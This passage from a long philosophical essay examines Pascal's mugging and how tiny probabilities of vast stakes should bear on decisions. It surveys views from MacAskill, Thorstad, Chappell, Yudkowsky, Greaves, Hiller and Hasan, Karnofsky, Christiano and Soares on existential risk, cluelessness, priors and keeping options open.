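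Mogensen suggests that even if the argument is valid, another way to avoid its conclusion is to doubt that we are important. It is better to do this by supposing that the danger is real but temporary and that nobody can do much about it. We might be as powerless as triceratops were against the asteroid. The alternative is to suppose that every later generation will face the same danger as ours, but a 15% risk of extinction in every century would leave less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Mogensen leans towards the view that we can do little, and is unsure whether reducing the risk of extinction would still be a high priority.

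### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill took back much of his scepticism. He said his earlier argument reasoned from base rates and long-run trends, and contrasted this with reasoning from how a particular process works. For several years he had informally compared the predictions of people who reasoned in these two ways. He thought those who reasoned from how the process works had done better on the early spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He acknowledged that he should have made the comparison more formally, and that expert forecasters don't share many of his present views.

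He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better since 2017. Investment in AI was quickly growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually rapid progress towards human-level AI over the next five to ten years, which he called "a special time". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse.

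This addresses a gap in the old argument from economic growth, which could not distinguish this century from the next few. A one-time expansion already under way does pick out a particular decade, but it doesn't establish that people can do more good per dollar in that decade. MacAskill had warned in his 2020 paper that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, and a decade containing a century's worth of events would be an extreme case. His informal test also covers only a few successes he recalled afterwards, so it is hard to say what likelihood ratio to assign it.

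### How much credence is enough

Someone may not need to think the hinge hypothesis is likely in order to act on it. Even in 2019, MacAskill thought that a 0.1% credence in the hypothesis might justify spending significant resources on what would be best if it were true. The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell disagree about when a small credence can have this much influence on a decision.

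In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or development, tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will last another four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. But if the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's risk adds about 200,000 centuries. The case for treating present risk as overwhelmingly important therefore depends on the high risk being temporary, which Thorstad thinks is probably false.

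Chappell replies that to show the stakes are low, a critic must show that the high-stakes scenario is vanishingly improbable, not just probably false. If there is a 1% chance that the danger is temporary, removing this century's risk is still worth 2,000 centuries in expectation. In this example, the possibility that the danger is temporary dominates the calculation unless its probability is below about one in 200,000.

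In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that it assigns a probability such as 1% without new evidence. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time. Most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities, because they are incompatible with one another. Thorstad would readily assign a probability below one in 10^100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols.

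The time of perils is far less silly than that, but Thorstad points out that the versions behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims. The risk must be 10% to 20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it's obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in 10^15.

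A reader of Chappell's original post raised a related worry, that anyone who gives a real chance to a very long future seems to need absurd confidence that humanity will not die out in, say, its 10,000th century. The reader withdrew it after noticing that the risk can fall gradually. If the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, a species that has survived 2,000 centuries has a one in 5,000 chance of reaching its 10 millionth. But that pattern puts this century's risk at about one in 2,000. People who think it is closer to one in five must still assume the steep fall in risk that Thorstad doubts.

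Thorstad also warns against making the same move repeatedly. A blogger he criticises assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a future with 10^52 happy people, so that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. If the estimate depended on 12 further assumptions with a probability of 1% each, it would fall to 10,000 lives. A strict maximiser might still consider that a large benefit, but just eight such assumptions have a combined probability of one in 10^16, low enough that Monton would ignore the scenario.

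In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that he had never tried to prove the 1% figure. He was arguing that it is a mistake to judge the stakes by the most likely model of the future alone. He also denied that Thorstad's low probability is the default that everyone else must argue against. Thorstad responded that academic readers already understand how uncertainty affects expected value, and that most of his own readers find these claims even less plausible than he does.

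Another commenter argued that the time of perils differs from the Christmas carols because people generally want to avoid disasters and may go on wanting this for as long as they exist, so at least one known force could lower the risk and keep it low. By contrast, hardly anyone wants everyone tied up and singing carols. This is the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for, though it doesn't establish how far the risk would fall or whether anything done now would change it.

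## Whether one action is likelier than another to have the enormous effect

A person who accepts that 3^^^3 lives might depend on one choice still has to work out which option would save them. The mugger's answer is to pay him five dollars, but his listener may doubt that paying is more likely to help than refusing. Soares suspects that no action is more likely than another to produce 3^^^3 units of good, at least until someone can explain how the universe came to be so large and one's own choice so central.

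This suspicion matters because a comparison of expected values depends only on their differences. If paying and refusing each have a one in 10^100 chance of saving the 3^^^3 people, only the five dollars differs between the two choices. A listener could then justify keeping the money without a ceiling on value or a leverage penalty. But the two chances must be equal or extremely close, because with 3^^^3 lives at stake, almost any difference between them would outweigh five dollars.

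### Cancellation and the missing digits

Several readers of *Pascal's Mugging* thought that paying the mugger was no more likely to save his victims than refusing, since he might kill them even if he gets the money or spare them even if he doesn't. One reader compared paying him to typing QWERTYUIOP. Typing it could set off nearly infinite suffering in some world outside our simulation, but people type it anyway because they have no reason to think it more likely to cause such a disaster than to prevent one.

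Yudkowsky replied that these are different stories, and that there is no reason to expect a program to calculate equal probabilities for them unless it was designed to make them match. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a probability difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex would determine which action had the higher expected value.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky adds a second obstacle. Suppose the prior probability that paying saves 3^^^3 people exactly equals the prior probability that paying kills them. If the mugger then says he will save them, the balance survives only if he is exactly as likely to say this when he plans to kill them as when he plans to save them. The two likelihoods would have to agree to about log(3^^^3) decimal places, a number that is itself roughly a tower of threes one level shorter than 3^^^3. Yudkowsky thinks this could happen only if some mathematical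 principle required it.

The physicist with the theory of dark energy tries to avoid the problem in the same way. She asks whether her equations could be true if the effects of her actions on humanity's chance of reaching the vast future balance out to the googolth decimal place. The Muggle doesn't see how. Only about 100 billion people will have lived before that future is settled, so he thinks her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion.

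### Real symmetry and conflicting reasons

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes cases where a principle does require the balance. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and they delay other people. Some of those people conceive a different child that day than they otherwise would have, and everything that child does becomes a consequence of the help. Over centuries, these effects are far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

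The actual good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the size of the total tends to grow with the square root of the number of effects. A million such effects typically leave a total of several hundred units or more, positive or negative.

The *expected* effects do cancel, however. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. A reasonable person gives the two stories equal credence, so their net contribution to the comparison is zero.

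This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The general principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the chance of red is 1/2, but if you divide them into ten colours, it is 1/10. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, since people rightly use one for a coin they know nothing about and scientists rely on one in medical trials. Nobody has worked out exactly what the restriction is, but Greaves thinks the restricted version clearly applies in the old lady case.

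Other cases have no such symmetry. Bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, which probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These later effects could be good or bad, and could be larger than the direct benefit. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where a person has some reason to think the unforeseen effects favour one action, some reason to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh the reasons. The argument that the world is overpopulated has no opposite argument that is exactly as plausible, and a person doesn't have to give each side a probability of one half just because the debate is unsettled.

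Typing QWERTYUIOP seems similar to helping the old lady. The mugging seems more similar to the bednets, because the mugger has stated his terms, and the reasons for believing he will keep his word differ from the reasons for believing he will break it.

Greaves considers representing this kind of uncertainty by a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. If paying has the higher expected value on some functions and refusing has it on others, the listener may do either. Under a stricter rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function, so both paying and refusing are wrong. Neither rule gives the verdict most people want, which is that the listener should refuse.

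Philosophers also disagree about how often real symmetry occurs. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even a choice between two chairs may not be perfectly balanced, since one may be nearer to a conversation or slightly more likely to have splinters, and either difference could have later effects.

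A tiny difference between two actions' chances of having an enormous effect matters only if the stakes are large enough. Suppose each action has about a 10^-100 chance of such an effect, and the chances differ by one part in a trillion. With 10^50 lives at stake, the difference is worth 10^-62 lives in expectation, which is negligible. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, it is worth 3^^^3 / 10^112 lives, which is still enormous. So roughly equal chances can be enough for the effects to cancel when 10^50 lives are at stake, but with 3^^^3 the chances must be exactly equal.

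### The muggers nobody has mentioned

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) claim that this kind of symmetry holds even after the mugger has spoken. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer is outlandish too. His trick is to draw attention to the remote possibilities that favor paying, so that the matching ones that favor refusing go unnoticed.

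Small probabilities still matter when an action changes them and nothing offsets the change. Driving a car has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the risk of harm counts. Similarly, if the mugger might knock Pascal out, Pascal should step back, even though the chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible. Stepping back makes a blow less likely at each of those moments, and staying put has no benefit that offsets this.

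The defence therefore depends on the claim that Pascal has no more reason to expect bliss from paying than from refusing. The stranger admits that some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, and that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should pay. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view that an exact match is incredible, this concession defeats the defence. Hiller and Hasan can answer that the equality comes from Pascal's lack of evidence, as in Greaves's simple cases, and not from a coincidence. But the mugger has told Pascal something, so they must also hold that his words provide no evidence.

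They also apply the defence to Balfour's mugger, who appeals to humanity's long-term future, and believe that at least some of the risks Balfour discusses have matching risks on the other side. Whether a risk has such a match has to be settled case by case. An asteroid survey, for example, is plainly more likely to prevent a collision than to cause one.

A similar argument compares giving the mugger five dollars with putting the money towards bednets. A child saved by the bednets might invent a way into other dimensions, where vast numbers of people need saving. That is absurdly unlikely, but so is the mugger's story, and it isn't obvious which is less likely. The argument doesn't undermine ordinary work against extinction, which is much more likely to prevent extinction than saving a random child is.

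This gives a reason not to pay the mugger, but tiny chances of enormous effects still determine what to do. If bednets have even a slightly better chance than the mugger of leading to 3^^^3 rescues, an expected-value maximiser should buy bednets because of those possible rescues in other dimensions, and should switch to anything with a better chance.

### What the mugger's words are evidence of

A reader suggested that the mugger's statement might be such weak evidence that the problem loses much of its force. Yudkowsky answered, "Nothing could possibly be that weak." Hiller and Hasan argue that the statement is evidence *against* the mugger's powers. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for someone's wallet, so people without such powers are far more likely to make such a claim.

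Suppose one powerless person in 1,000 would try it, and one powerful being in a million. Hearing the offer then makes it 1,000 times less likely, in terms of odds, that the speaker has powers. This is a good reason to become more sceptical, but it doesn't settle whether to pay. Let p be the probability that he has the powers, after hearing him speak. Counting only what he himself might do, the expected number of lives saved by paying is

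p × (chance he saves them if paid − chance he saves them if refused) × 3^^^3

The evidence about wallets lowers p, perhaps from 10^-20 to 10^-23, which makes no visible difference to the product. The product's sign depends on the bracket. Paying has a vastly higher expected value than refusing if a being with such powers is even slightly more likely to save the people when paid, but refusing is better by a similar margin if he is slightly more likely to do the opposite of what he promised.

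Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about the bracket. One thought that people keep their word more often than chance, and that this should hold at least weakly for any thinking being. Another replied that what we know about people tells us little about someone who claims not to be an ordinary person. A third imagined a mugger who had always kept his promises about smaller things. Someone answered that a brain disease that makes him lie is enormously more probable than newly acquired magic powers. This is true, but it again concerns p rather than the bracket.

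Hanson made a related suggestion in the same discussion: we might assume that harm to vast numbers of people is only weakly correlated with what a random person claims to be able to affect, rather than assume that such harm is improbable. Vast numbers of people could then be in danger, but a stranger's claims would be poor evidence about how to save them. The correlation would have to be extremely weak, though. If the man's words change the difference in the probability of harm between paying and refusing by even 10^-1000, that change dominates when 3^^^3 lives are at stake. To make the change small enough, Hanson needs something like his other argument, which is based on how few people can have such power.

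A more practical reply splits the mugger's story into two claims. The first is that payoffs on this scale are physically possible. The second is that, if they are, giving him the money is a better way to get them than doing something else with it. No realistic evidence makes the first claim improbable enough to ignore, but the second is easy to reject. For example, the listener could keep the five dollars for a later mugger who offers proof, such as writing his offer across the sky in glowing letters. Suppose there is a 10^-30 chance that the first mugger is honest, and a 10^-25 chance that having the money will make it possible to pay an honest mugger who offers proof. Refusing is then 100,000 times as likely to save the 3^^^3 people.

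This reply requires only that one action be likelier than the other to have the enormous effect, not that their chances match exactly, so Yudkowsky's point about decimal places doesn't apply. Its weakness is that both probabilities are guesses. The decision also still depends on the 3^^^3 people, since the listener is now saving the money for their sake.

### The number he names

Mowshowitz's objection to rewarding large numbers applies to honest muggers as well as frauds. As one reader pointed out, someone who really could destroy a vast population would do better to exaggerate its size by a factor of ten and ask for ten dollars instead of five. The listener learns very little from a number too large to check or even imagine.

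Another reader turned this into a rule for lowering credence as the threat grows. This reader would worry if someone threatened to kill one person unless paid $5,000. A threat to kill ten people would be slightly less worrying, and a threat to kill 1,000 would be about a tenth as worrying. The reader would ignore a threat to kill a million. The rule is sensible for human threats, because few people could kill a million others but many can say they will.

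Yudkowsky objected that events don't become less probable because they would be worse. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and they could not rule that out merely because it would kill so many people. The appearance of the first self-copying molecule in the ancient seas was a small event with an immense effect. Both examples concern natural processes, though, whereas a stranger making a threat may have a motive to exaggerate. One can therefore consistently discount large numbers in a stranger's threats and still take them at face value in a physics calculation.

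But the incentive to lie can lower credence only so far. The probability that a man is honest, given that he names 3^^^3, equals the probability that he is honest and names it, divided by the probability that he names it, honest or not. The divisor can't exceed 1, so the result can't be lower than the probability that he is honest and names it. If the prior probability of meeting an honest mugger who names 3^^^3 is 10^-100, then the listener's credence can't fall below 10^-100, however many liars there are, unless that prior is lowered.

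Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries choosing such a prior. He puts the probability that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000))

This gives a promise of one day about a one in a billion chance of being kept, and however many days the mugger promises, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has arranged for 2^x others to silently make the same promise, where x is the number of days promised. If the mugger promises 100 days, so do about 10^30 others, and the expected gain is no longer small. Pascal responds with a new function that falls exponentially. The mugger asks what justifies it, apart from Pascal's wish to keep his wallet, and Pascal has no answer. He could respond to each new story with a steeper function, but he would be choosing the function to get the decision he wants. This is why Hiller and Hasan prefer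 the argument from unmentioned muggers.

### Shrinking rough estimates

A high estimate from a shaky calculation may be more likely to reflect an error than a remarkable opportunity. Holden Karnofsky used this idea to answer the mugger in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, published in 2011 by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He treats an estimate as a noisy measurement of an action's true value and combines it with a prior that describes how valuable such actions usually are.

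Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates the value of an action at X, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. The adjusted estimate is

X/(1 + s²)

If an estimate X is very rough, the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets s equal to X. The adjusted estimate is then X/(1 + X²).

| Original estimate | Adjusted, if the error is as large as the estimate | Adjusted, if the error is 1 |
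|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | About 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | About 0.01 | 50 |

Once a very rough estimate exceeds 1, raising it further makes the action look worse. A claim of 10 counts as about 0.1, and a claim of 3^^^3 counts as about 1/3^^^3, so the mugger weakens his case by naming a larger number. A careful estimate of 100 still counts for a lot, which fits the common view that well-supported figures deserve more trust than invented ones.

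The result depends on the bell curve, whose tails are extremely thin. Under this prior, only about one action in 10^23 has a value above 10. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) objects that we have no good reason to be so confident. A bell curve centred on 0 also treats large harms as just as likely as large benefits. This fits a programme to deflect asteroids poorly, because the programme will almost certainly either achieve nothing or save everyone.

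A prior with a heavier tail gives a very different answer. Suppose 999 projects in 1,000 are worth nothing and one is worth a million. Someone estimates a project's value at a million, with an error of a million. That estimate is about 1.65 times as probable for the valuable project as for a worthless one, so the adjusted value is about 1,650. Karnofsky's formula gives an adjusted value of one millionth. Even a one in 10,000 chance that the heavier-tailed prior is correct would leave the project worth about 0.16, far more than the formula gives.

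Better evidence also has more effect under this prior. If the error falls to 100,000, the estimate becomes about 5 × 10^21 times as probable for the valuable project, and the adjusted value rises to almost the full million, compared with only one ten-thousandth under the bell curve. Someone who used the bell curve for every question would, like the Muggle, dismiss a good theory of dark energy because of the size of the future it allows.

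The simplicity prior has a very heavy tail, since a universe with enormous payoffs takes only slightly longer to describe than one without them. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore doesn't solve the mugging for someone who starts from that prior, because it assumes the point in dispute, that extreme values are rare enough.

Karnofsky answered the 2013 criticism by saying that his prior is about how good an action is compared with other actions, not about how many lives are at stake. Suppose one project seems to have a one in 10^10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, and another has a 50% chance of saving one. The first may have a smaller advantage than it seems, because the person saved by the second may go on to help others, with some small chance of an enormous result that nobody has counted. Karnofsky agreed that his method does not rule out charities that work on human extinction. It counts against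 those that rely on the size of the stakes without a strong case for their impact.

Understood this way, the adjustment is a formal version of Soares's suspicion. It is a reason to expect a huge calculated gap between two actions to shrink as people learn more, but the gap may not become small compared with 3^^^3.

### Keeping options open

Christiano thinks that if utility is large but bounded, decisions should be fairly normal even when 3^^^3 units of good are possible. He advises people to "maximize option value, figure out what's going on, stay sane". If there is a way to achieve the enormous good, people who survive, keep their choices open and learn more about the universe are probably the most likely to find it.

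This advice can be tested on Soares's imaginary opponent, who wants everyone to do whatever seems most likely to please the beings who run our simulation. Suppose a ritual has a 10^-20 chance of earning 3^^^3 happy lives from them, and humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of eventually learning another way to secure those lives. Suppose too that devoting itself to the ritual would reduce humanity's chance by a millionth of its size, or 10^-11. That reduction is a billion times larger than the chance the ritual offers. Both figures multiply the same 3^^^3 lives, so the number of lives doesn't affect the comparison, and humanity should keep learning rather than devote itself to the ritual.

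Soares called this a fine response to the opponent. He added that one could also say the opponent is simply mistaken to rate the insane plan above business as usual.

The advice is weaker against rituals that require no sacrifice. Humming a tune every morning would hardly reduce what humanity can learn, so even a tiny reason to think the simulators like humming would favour it. If there is no such reason, Greaves's symmetry applies and the humming can be ignored. If there is a weak one, the advice is to look into it, but that gives no reason not to hum in the meantime. An offer that expires at once raises a similar difficulty, since the listener can't investigate first. The answer then depends on which chance is larger, and the advice gives only a general reason to expect the larger one to come from staying alive and informed.

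Christiano also disagrees with part of Soares's original suspicion. He thinks we can say a lot about which actions are more likely to lead to 3^^^3 units of good without first knowing how the universe came to be so large. Soares accepted this. An explanation of our place in the universe would help, but people don't need one to see that a civilisation that destroys itself has fewer chances than one that survives.

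None of this works if utility is unbounded, because then no outcome is the best, or close to the best, and a person can't ask which action makes such an outcome most likely. Caution might double the chance of 3^^^3 happy lives while haste doubles the chance of 3^^^^3, and caution might again be more likely to produce some still larger number. If this never stops, there is no outcome whose probability settles which action is better. Christiano finds talk of infinite stakes almost meaningless. He thinks staying sane still *feels* like the right policy when someone describes the stakes that way, but he doesn't think anyone can derive that policy from unbounded utilities.

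Soares said he doesn't feel too confused about how to act in real life. He remains somewhat confused about how to justify it formally.
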